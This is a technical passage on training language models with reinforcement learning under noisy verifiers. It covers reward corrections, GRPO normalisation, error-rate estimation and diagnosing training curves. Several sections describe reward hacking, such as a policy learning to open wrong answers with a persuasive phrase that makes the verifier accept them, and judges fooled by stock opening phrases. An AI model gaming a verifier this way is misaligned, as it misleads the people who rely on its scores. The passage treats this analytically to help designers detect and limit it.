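Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a correction from supervised learning with mislabelled data. For a pass-or-fail reward, it amounts to solving the formula above for $r^*$:

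$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho_+}{J}$$

In the example, the corrected reward is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for a pass and −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.167 for a fail. A right answer passes 70 per cent of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1, which is the intended reward. A wrong answer passes 10 per cent of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0, also as intended.

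However, the correction increases the variance. Wang, Liu and Li suggest blending the raw and corrected rewards, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. The table shows an equal blend.

| Reward | Pass | Fail | Bias, right answers | Bias, wrong answers | Variance, right answers | Variance, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Equal blend | 1.25 | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
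| Corrected | 1.5 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

With a single verdict per answer, this trade-off has limited use because all three rewards make it equally easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers grows from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1, but the standard deviations grow by the same factors.

Even after the correction, the verifier's errors increase the number of samples needed. For a version of Q-learning that can sample any action in any state, Wang, Liu and Li prove that the increase is at most a factor of order $1/J^2$ when there are two possible rewards. Comparing two policies gives almost the same factor. Suppose one policy is right 50 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. With $J = 0.6$, their pass rates are 40 and 46 per cent, and detecting the difference takes 2.8 times as many answers as with a perfect verifier.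 At $J = 0.3$ it takes about 11 times as many. The raw reward requires just as many samples as the corrected one.

The correction matters more when the agent gets a reward at every step and can affect how long a run lasts. In the simulated task CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step in which it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200 steps. Wang, Liu and Li replaced some of these rewards with −1. At a noise level of 0.7, 70 per cent of the rewards become −1, so a step is worth −0.4 on average and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once. DQN, a standard algorithm, averaged 17 steps at this noise level on uncorrected rewards and 186 on corrected ones.

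Averaging the observed rewards without correcting them generally did not produce good CartPole policies, because the bias remained. Combining averaging with correction often worked better than correction alone.

### More than two possible rewards

The same method works for any finite set of rewards. Let $R$ be the list of possible rewards and $C$ the confusion matrix, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability of observing reward $k$ when the intended reward is $j$. The corrected rewards $\hat R$ must average to the intended ones in every row, so $C\hat R = R$ and

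$$\hat R = C^{-1}R$$

The number of samples needed is then of order $1/\det(C)^2$. The determinant of $C$ is zero when the observed rewards don't contain enough information to recover the intended ones. With two possible rewards, it equals $J$.

With three or more reward levels, the correction can change the relative spacing between them. Suppose a grader awards 0, 0.5 or 1, and its only mistake is giving 0.5 to 40 per cent of the answers that deserve 0. The corrected rewards are −0.33, 0.5 and 1, so an answer that deserves 0 now receives 0.6 × (−0.33) + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0 on average. The gaps between adjacent rewards were equal before the correction and are now 0.83 and 0.5.

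For continuous rewards, Wang, Liu and Li divide the range into intervals. Narrower intervals lose less detail but require more error rates.

### Why a global correction cancels in GRPO

Suppose one of the four answers in a GRPO group passes. The raw rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which GRPO converts to 1.73 for the pass and −0.58 for each fail. The corrected rewards are 1.5 for the pass and −0.167 for each fail, and GRPO converts them to the same numbers. Subtracting the mean cancels the shift by $\rho_+$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the division by $J$.

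Dividing by $J$ after the normalisation makes the update larger. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which a smaller penalty weight would also do. If the correction uses different error rates for different kinds of prompt, it also changes how much each kind contributes to training.

### Forward correction

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call the replacement reward a backward correction. They also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the log-probability gradient of each answer by

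$$w = r - (1-\rho_-)$$

In the example, the weight is 0.3 for a pass and −0.7 for a fail. The average weight is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, or $-J$, for wrong answers. Discouraging wrong answers has the same average effect as encouraging right ones, because the log-probability gradients average zero over all answers. The expected update is therefore $J$ times the expected update with perfect rewards.

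The forward correction is the raw reward minus a fixed baseline of $1-\rho_-$, so both give the same expected update. The false-negative rate therefore affects only the variance of the updates and how they interact with other parts of training. For example, if all the answers to a prompt fail, GRPO gives them zero weight, while the forward correction makes all of them less likely.

To keep their corrections from cancelling out, Cai and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation. The backward correction subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group, and the forward correction subtracts no group average. The corrected runs therefore differ from ordinary GRPO in both normalisation and rewards.

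In the main test with real verifier errors, a program compared each final answer with the answer key. TinyV, a small language model, re-checked some of the rejected answers to estimate the false-negative rate. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
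|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based program | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Program with re-checking | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Re-checking and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the rule-based program by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but with eight attempts at each problem it did slightly worse than the program on two of the four models. Re-checking alone lowered the score on three models, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers.

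The gains may not come from knowing the error rate. In a test with artificial errors and a true false-negative rate of 0.2, the forward correction worked about equally well with assumed rates around that value. Training with the same normalisation and an arbitrary baseline would be a useful control.

Overestimating the error rates hurt performance with the backward correction. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the small denominator, which increases the variance. But with a single pair of error rates, the denominator enlarges the useful differences by the same factor as the noise, so the cause may instead be that the updates became too large.

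### Noise-corrected GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) applies the replacement reward to GRPO and to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, the correction divides every reward difference by $J$, which restores the expected gradient to its full size.

They first flipped correct verdicts at random while training small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the final accuracy with Dr. GRPO.

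| Model | False-positive and false-negative rates | $J$ | No noise | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

In the third row, the corrected model did better than the model trained without noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. The correction only multiplies the reward differences by 1/0.7, so uncorrected training with a weaker KL penalty and a suitable learning rate might perform equally well.

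For GRPO itself, they keep the replacement reward but change the divisor, because the corrected rewards of a group vary more than the intended ones. They estimate the intended variance by subtracting the part due to verifier errors:

$$Z = \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat r) - \bar r\,\frac{\rho_-(1-\rho_-)}{J^2} - (1-\bar r)\,\frac{\rho_+(1-\rho_+)}{J^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean corrected reward. The two fractions are the variances from the earlier example, 0.58 and 0.25. If half the answers to a prompt are right, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67. Subtracting 0.42 for the errors leaves 0.25, the variance of the intended rewards.

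This estimate is unreliable in small groups. If six of eight answers pass in the example, $Z$ is −0.02, but a variance can't be negative. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number, but dividing by its square root can make the update very large.

They also tested the method with two public reward models, whose scores they turned into pass-or-fail verdicts. Qwen3-0.6B, trained with GRPO, reached the following accuracies on GSM8K.

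| Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected, usual divisor | Corrected, adjusted divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues take the second column as evidence that correcting the mean isn't enough. But the first two columns should be the same apart from rounding and chance, because the correction cancels when GRPO uses the usual divisor. They differ by −3.7 and +0.7 points, which suggests that chance can change the results as much as the full method does, with its gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points.

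With Dr. GRPO and the same reward models, correction raised accuracy by about 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B, and by 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

### Estimating the error rates

The most direct way to estimate the rates is to label a random sample of the policy's own answers carefully and compare the labels with the verifier's verdicts. Only wrong answers help to estimate the false-positive rate, and only right ones help with the false-negative rate. With $n$ independent answers of the relevant kind, the standard error is

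$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

A false-positive rate of 0.1 estimated from 200 labelled wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.02, and a false-negative rate of 0.3 estimated from 200 labelled right answers has a standard error of about 0.03. The resulting estimate of $J = 1 - 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.6$ has a standard error of about 0.04.

It is best to label only one answer per prompt. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker's failures were correlated at 0.53 across eight answers to the same prompt. With that correlation, 200 answers from 25 prompts give only as much information as about 42 independent answers, and the standard error for an error rate of 0.1 rises to almost 0.05.

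El Mansouri and colleagues instead started from correct reference solutions and damaged half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs to code. This makes it easy to produce many labels, but a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than a changed number.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by re-checking about 10 per cent of rejected answers, chosen at random. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers pass and 600 fail. If the re-check overturns 12 of 60 rejections, about 120 of the 600 rejected answers were right. The estimated false-negative rate is 120 / (120 + 400) = 0.23. Its standard error is nearly 0.05, so they average the estimates over successive updates.

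The calculation assumes that every passed answer is right and that the re-check makes no mistakes. If the second verifier also accepts 5 per cent of the 480 wrong answers, the estimate rises to about 0.26. Estimating the false-positive rate requires re-checking some of the passed answers too.

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that a checker rejects, which can differ widely from the share of its rejections that are correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 per cent of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Assuming every answer it passed was correct, its false-negative rate would be 37 per cent if it passed 40 per cent of all answers, and 4 per cent if it passed 90 per cent.

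### How the rates vary

The next table shows some measured rates. The first two rows come from Gupta and Joshi's survey and the others from El Mansouri and colleagues' damaged solutions.

| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | Competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | Competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
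| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Language models used as checkers more often err by accepting wrong ones, though AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Unit tests also tend to accept faulty programs, but when a language model wrote new tests to repair weak tests, 61.9 per cent of the new ones were defective and rejected the reference solution.

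A verifier's error rates also depend on the subject and the settings. Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based checkers that rejected 7 to 14 per cent of right answers in mathematics but 42 to 65 per cent in general science. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same correctly rewritten answers. It is therefore better to measure the error rates of the verifier in use than to rely on published rates for its type.

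The rates can also change as answers improve. One verifier without reference answers had a false-positive rate that rose from 32 to 83 per cent when stronger models wrote the answers. At 83 per cent, $J$ can be no higher than 0.17. The comparison used different models, so it doesn't show how fast the rate would change during training, but it is a good reason to repeat the measurement.

### When errors depend on the question or the answer

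So far we have assumed that all right answers are equally likely to be rejected and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. If these chances also depend on other features of the answer, a correction based on average rates can leave a harmful bias.

Suppose the verifier accepts 5 per cent of ordinary wrong answers but 80 per cent of those that begin with a persuasive phrase. If one wrong answer in 15 begins that way, the overall false-positive rate is 0.1. With a false-negative rate of 0.3, the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.167 for a rejected one, as before. Ordinary wrong answers average −0.08, while those with the phrase average 1.17, more than the 1.00 for right answers. The policy therefore learns to use the phrase, even though the correction is exact on average over all wrong answers.

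Such weaknesses are common. In tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, single symbols and stock opening phrases raised average false-positive rates to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Measuring the rates again doesn't solve the problem, because if all the wrong answers in the example used the phrase, the false-positive rate would be 0.8 and $J$ would be −0.1, and there would be no useful signal to restore.

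Cai and colleagues express the remaining bias as a covariance. If $w$ is an answer's weight and $u$ its log-probability gradient,

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,u \mid r^*] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid r^*]\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid r^*] + \operatorname{Cov}(w, u \mid r^*)$$

The error rates determine only the first term. The covariance is zero if, among equally correct answers, the verdict is unrelated to anything the policy can change.

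When errors depend on the question but $J$ is positive for every question, they mainly change how much each question counts. A wrong answer key is worse because the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one that matches the key. This makes $J$ negative for that question, and a correction based on the overall rates magnifies the mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which forward correction failed on keys made from the model's own wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates.

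In one test, Cai and colleagues kept the false-positive rate at 0.2 but set the false-negative rate to 0.05 for some answer formats and 0.45 for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6 per cent without correction, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one. The uncorrected model scored below its untrained score of 20.3, although $J$ was positive for every format (0.75 or 0.35). The change in normalisation may therefore account for part of the recovery.

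A designer who can tell the formats apart can use separate error rates for each. A pass then receives a reward of 1.07 in the reliable formats and 2.29 in the others, and right answers average 1 in both. Group normalisation doesn't cancel this correction when a group contains both kinds of format.

Another option is to learn the error pattern during training. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, point out that similar situations often have similar rewards, which a separately estimated confusion matrix does not account for. They train a network to predict the distribution of observed rewards in each situation and treat the most likely value as the intended reward. Their methods achieved the highest return, or came within 5 per cent of it, in 44 of 48 test settings, while the best earlier method did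 so in 11.

Chen and colleagues still assume that the errors depend only on the intended reward. Their network also works only if the intended reward is observed more often than any other. If a verifier accepts 80 per cent of the wrong answers that begin with a certain phrase, the network learns to classify these answers as passes.

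## Accounting for group normalisation

When a verifier only passes or fails an answer, any increasing transformation of the reward just shifts and rescales it. GRPO, however, divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which depends on how often the policy passes that prompt, so it scales the rewards more for some prompts than for others. This has the same effect as applying a nonlinear transformation to each prompt's success probability before averaging over the prompts, even if the designer never intended it.

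### Why GRPO maximises an arcsine

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly, and suppose the verifier makes no mistakes. The reward then has a mean of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a large group the sample values come close to these, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\bigl(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\bigr)$$

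The first step is the REINFORCE gradient with $p$ as its baseline. The second is the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) uses this argument to compare several algorithms. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, maximises $p$ itself, as plain REINFORCE does.

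Statisticians already used the arcsine to stabilise the variance of a measured proportion, a property that *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out. On the arcsine scale, a pass rate estimated from a given number of answers has about the same sampling error whatever the value of $p$.

Rejection sampling draws $M$ answers to a prompt, averages the log-probability gradients of the correct ones, and skips the prompt if none are correct. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, the expected gradient over correct answers is $\nabla p/p$, which is the gradient of $\ln p$. The prompt is skipped with probability $(1-p)^M$, so the expected update is $\nabla p$ multiplied by $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$. This weight approaches $1/p$ as $M$ grows.

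The table compares the weights on a small improvement in $p$. Only the ratios within a row matter, because changing the step size rescales the whole row.

| Method | Objective in large groups | $p=0.02$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 7.1 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| GRPO, 8 answers | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
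| Rejection sampling, many answers | $\ln p$ | 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 answers | $\ln p$ | 7.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose one update could raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 0.02 to 0.06, and another could raise the success rate on a medium prompt from 0.50 to 0.56. Dr. GRPO favours the second, which adds more to the average success rate. GRPO with large groups favours the first, because the first is a gain of 0.21 on the arcsine scale and the second is a gain of 0.12. With eight answers per group, the preference for hard prompts is much weaker, because most groups for such a prompt contain no successes.

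Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to $p$. With a single prompt they are equivalent, and a policy that can answer every prompt correctly maximises them all. In other cases, the earlier rule for combining noisy trajectories gives a partial answer. It weights each prompt by the possible improvement divided by the variance of the reward, assuming that the log-probability gradients vary about equally on all prompts. If training raises the log-odds of success by the same amount everywhere, the possible improvement is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance, so equal weights are best. If it could raise $p$ itself by the same amount everywhere, hard and easy prompts should get even more weight than GRPO gives them.

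### How false passes affect hard prompts

If verifier errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the observed pass rate is $\tilde p = \rho_+ + Jp$. GRPO now divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and a true improvement raises the pass rate by only $J$ times as much. In large groups the weight on a true improvement is therefore

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}}$$

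*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the gap between the average normalised rewards of right and wrong answers.

On a hard prompt with $p = 0.02$, a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05 and no false negatives correctly passes 0.02 of all attempts and wrongly passes 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. This makes $\tilde p$ 0.069, and 71 per cent of the passes are false. The weight falls from 7.1 to 3.7, mostly because the false passes raise the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.25. The signal factor $J$ falls only from 1 to 0.95. At $p = 0.5$, the same verifier lowers the weight only from 2.0 to 1.9.

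Detecting a small improvement on the hard prompt now takes about 3.6 times as many answers as it would with a perfect verifier. No divisor can change this, because one that restores the weight to 7.1, such as the noise-corrected divisor in the previous section, also magnifies the false passes. If the possible gains in log-odds are equal, then under the weighting rule rewards on the hard prompt should count about 0.3 times as much as those at $p = 0.5$, but GRPO with large groups counts them twice as much.

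False negatives do less harm than false positives on hard prompts. With $J = 0.3$ and $p = 0.02$, the weight is 3.9 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 if they are all false positives. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programming tasks with artificial verifier errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, at $J = 0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. This fits the formula, since most of the problems are probably hard for a model that solves a fifth of them, but the difference between the two error types is small.

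On easy prompts, false negatives do more harm. In the model of Rad and colleagues, if the verifier accepts every right answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ after $t$ steps. If the verifier sometimes rejects right answers, the share falls only as $1/t$, because the standard deviation no longer shrinks towards zero as the policy improves.

### What happens in a small group

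Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for groups of any size. If $k$ of $G$ answers pass, the GRPO update for the prompt is

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the passing and failing answers. Dividing by $\sigma$ leaves one factor of $\sigma$ in the update. Dr. GRPO's update has $\sigma^2$ instead. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, keeps GRPO's factor but discards groups with $\sigma = 0$ and samples others to replace them. The formula describes the first step after sampling, with pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty.

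When all the rewards in a group agree, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, $\sigma$ is zero and the group contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems for which they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates. They found that 44 per cent of groups would be unanimous with eight answers per problem, and 17 per cent with 64. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that filtering out unanimous groups changes only the scale of GRPO's objective, so DAPO's filter avoids wasted updates without changing the goal.

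Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model. On the hardest quarter of the prompts, GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Since $\sigma$ is never above 0.5, GRPO's updates are at least twice as long as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate, so step size may explain part of the difference.

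False passes can make a group with no right answers look informative. On the hard prompt, with eight answers per group, a perfect verifier leaves 85 per cent of groups unanimous. With the 5 per cent false-positive rate, only 56 per cent are unanimous, and about two-thirds of the mixed groups contain no right answer. DAPO's filter keeps these groups because their rewards are mixed.

When rewards are divided by the population standard deviation, a single pass among eight answers gets a normalised reward of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ and each failure gets −0.38. A pass in an evenly split group gets 1. Without this division, as in Dr. GRPO, the two passes get 0.875 and 0.5, so GRPO exaggerates the lone pass more. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the clipping in GRPO's loss gives little protection, because it limits how far the policy's probabilities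 can move but does not change the normalised reward.

They are concerned about lucky guesses, which even a correct verifier passes. Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every pass the same positive weight and scales the negative weights on failures to balance the passes. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 36.6 per cent over eight mathematics benchmarks with SignBalance, 34.2 with GRPO or Dr. GRPO, and 36.3 with DAPO. On MATH-500, where answers are hard to guess, the model scored 53.6 with SignBalance and 56.6 with GRPO. SignBalance also gives less weight to hard prompts. Substituting its weights into the derivation above gives $-\ln(1-p)$ as the large-group objective, so a small improvement at $p = 0.98$ counts about 49 times as much as the same improvement at $p = 0.02$.

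If a phrase triggers false passes, as in the earlier example, a response containing it gets its largest normalised reward on prompts where no other response passes. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

Continuous scores create a similar problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if seven answers have the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets the same large normalised reward however small the difference is. When the true differences are small, dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns rating errors into full-sized updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing this division improved quality and diversity when the rewards came from a reward model, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

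Subtracting a penalty from the reward before normalisation can have the same effect. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting the KL penalty into the reward changes GRPO's objective. In a group where every answer passes, for example, the rewards differ only in the penalty, so dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those differences up to unit variance. The paper instead adds its penalty after normalisation.

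### Adding noise on purpose

*ReDit* uses this enlargement by adding an independent random number to each reward before GRPO normalises the group. The number has a mean of zero and usually comes from either a uniform distribution between −0.05 and 0.05 or a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 0.029.

Adding normal noise to the rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 89.1 to 90.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 48.0 to 52.6 per cent on MATH. A vision version of the model improved from 43.1 to 44.7 per cent on Geometry3K. Models trained with the noise for 1,000 steps did about as well as, or better than, models trained without it for 9,000. The paper attributes this partly to higher reward variance, but that argument fails, as explained earlier. It also argues that the noise gives unanimous groups a gradient and prevents the very large updates that can follow when an answer changes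 from wrong to right.

The noise can't carry information about the answers, because it doesn't depend on them. It also has very little effect in a mixed group. With one pass among eight, it raises the variance of the rewards by less than 1 per cent, so the lone pass still gets a normalised reward of about 2.6. The second part of the explanation is therefore doubtful, at least for mixed groups.

In a unanimous group, the answers' rewards differ only by the noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation increases the noise's standard deviation from about 0.03 to 1, and the policy takes a step in a random direction. Each answer is equally likely to gain or lose, so these steps average zero. Their size doesn't depend on the size of the noise, unless the noise is as small as the constant that implementations add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

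This is hard to reconcile with *ReDit*'s own tests of noise size, where a range of 0.01 helped much less than 0.05, although both should produce the same random steps in unanimous groups. The difference may be due to chance, or to the additional scores for format and reasoning steps in the GSM8K reward. A range of 0.5 made performance worse, which is easier to explain, because noise that large obscures the difference between a pass and a fail.

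The noise also raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.6 points with Dr. GRPO, almost as much as the 1.7 points with GRPO. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so noise of 0.03 in a unanimous group stays about 30 times smaller than the reward difference of 0.875 for a lone pass. Enlarged noise can't explain the gain with Dr. GRPO, then, unless the optimiser rescaled the small updates.

Exploration may still explain why noise helps. On a prompt that the model always fails, random steps may eventually lead to a right answer, which GRPO can then reinforce. This fits the findings that noise had no noticeable effect when added to a reward model's continuous scores, which seldom tie, and that it worked better than discarding unanimous groups. However, *ReDit* also cites earlier work in which random rewards alone improved Qwen models. Its gains on Llama and Mistral models are therefore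 better evidence that the effect is general than its gains on Qwen, though they don't identify the cause.

A designer could look for the cause of the gain by adding noise only to unanimous groups in one run and only to mixed groups in another. If the gain came from exploration, the first run should keep most of it, and the model should start to solve prompts it had always failed.

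## Reading reward noise from training curves

Most designers can't do a controlled experiment for every training run, so they have to judge from the training curves whether errors in the reward are doing harm. The curve they usually have is the observed reward, which isn't enough on its own because it includes those errors.

### Three curves to plot

Suppose a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 30 per cent of right ones. If the policy is right 40 per cent of the time, the observed reward averages 0.34. If that average later rises to 0.46, the policy may now be right 60 per cent of the time, or it may still be right only 40 per cent of the time but have learned to make mistakes that the verifier accepts 30 per cent of the time.

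The second curve should therefore show a trusted score, meaning an independent estimate of the intended reward. In controlled studies, researchers have a correct verifier and add the errors themselves, so they can use that verifier to compute the score. Elsewhere, the designer can use carefully labelled samples like those used to estimate error rates, drawing new ones at several points in training. With 200 independent answers, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points.

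It is best to compute the observed reward and the trusted score on the same answers, because the gap between their curves then comes only from errors in the reward. If the observed reward comes from training problems and the trusted score from other problems, the gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

A constant gap may be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines wrong programs that pass the tests supplied with a set of programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The share of false passes didn't grow over 800 steps. A gap that widens during training is more worrying, because the policy may be learning to produce wrong outputs that get rewarded.

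The trusted score is also the right curve for comparing transformations. Average log rewards and average linear rewards are on different scales, and each policy was trained to raise its own average.

The third thing to plot is the spread across seeds, and each run should have its own line. The runs should differ only in their random numbers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed, so the average would describe none of them well. If half of all runs collapse, there is a one in eight chance that a set of three runs will include no collapse.

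Runs should also be compared at the same step. Comparing their best scores instead favours runs with more checkpoints and hides any later decline.

### Five patterns

The patterns below compare the trusted score with that of a run with correct rewards. The definitions of the first, third and fourth come from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026).

- **Delay:** the score rises more slowly but ends at about the same level.
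- **Lower endpoint:** the score is still somewhat lower when training ends, and may still be rising.
- **Plateau:** the score improves, then stalls well below the level it should reach, often while the observed reward is close to its maximum.
- **Collapse:** the score falls, sometimes to almost zero.
- **No learning:** the score stays close to where it started.

### Random errors and the sign of J

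For verifier errors that depend only on whether an answer is right, Rad and colleagues derive an equation for the speed of learning with GRPO. As before, $p$ is the probability of a right answer to a prompt and $\tilde p$ is the observed pass rate. If one logit controls $p$, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts training steps. The fraction is the weight that GRPO gives to a true improvement, as derived earlier. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from the policy gradient, which is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The other converts the change in the logit into a change in $p$.

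Everything except $J$ is positive, so $p$ rises towards 1 if $J$ is above zero, doesn't change on average if $J$ is zero, and falls towards 0 if $J$ is below zero. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", because noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends.

They estimate that at $J = 0.5$ training takes about twice as many steps. The factor of two is exact at $p = 0.5$ if the two error rates are equal. At other values of $p$ the slowdown is greater, because false verdicts raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Learning is three times slower at $p = 0.1$, and raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about 2.4 times as many steps.

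The programming experiment mentioned earlier tested this equation. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 problems without a KL penalty and ran each setting five times.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
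| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The directions agree with the equation. The shared endpoint remains a prediction, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind.

The last row fits the equation less well. According to the equation, learning at the untrained model's success rate should be between three and eight times slower at $J = -0.1$ than at $J = 0.3$, and in the opposite direction. But accuracy fell by 12.6 points in the last row and rose by at most 3.2 at $J = 0.3$. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have written longer answers. Answers that exceeded the length limit received a reward of zero even if they were on the way to being right, which would have pushed $J$ even lower.

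Because $\eta$ and $J$ multiply each other, a low learning rate can produce the same slow curve as a noisy verifier. Comparing the observed reward with the trusted score can separate these causes. If the verifier's error rates are constant, a 10-point rise in the trusted score raises the observed reward by only $10J$ points, whereas with correct rewards and a low learning rate, both rise by 10.

### How much random noise a policy tolerates

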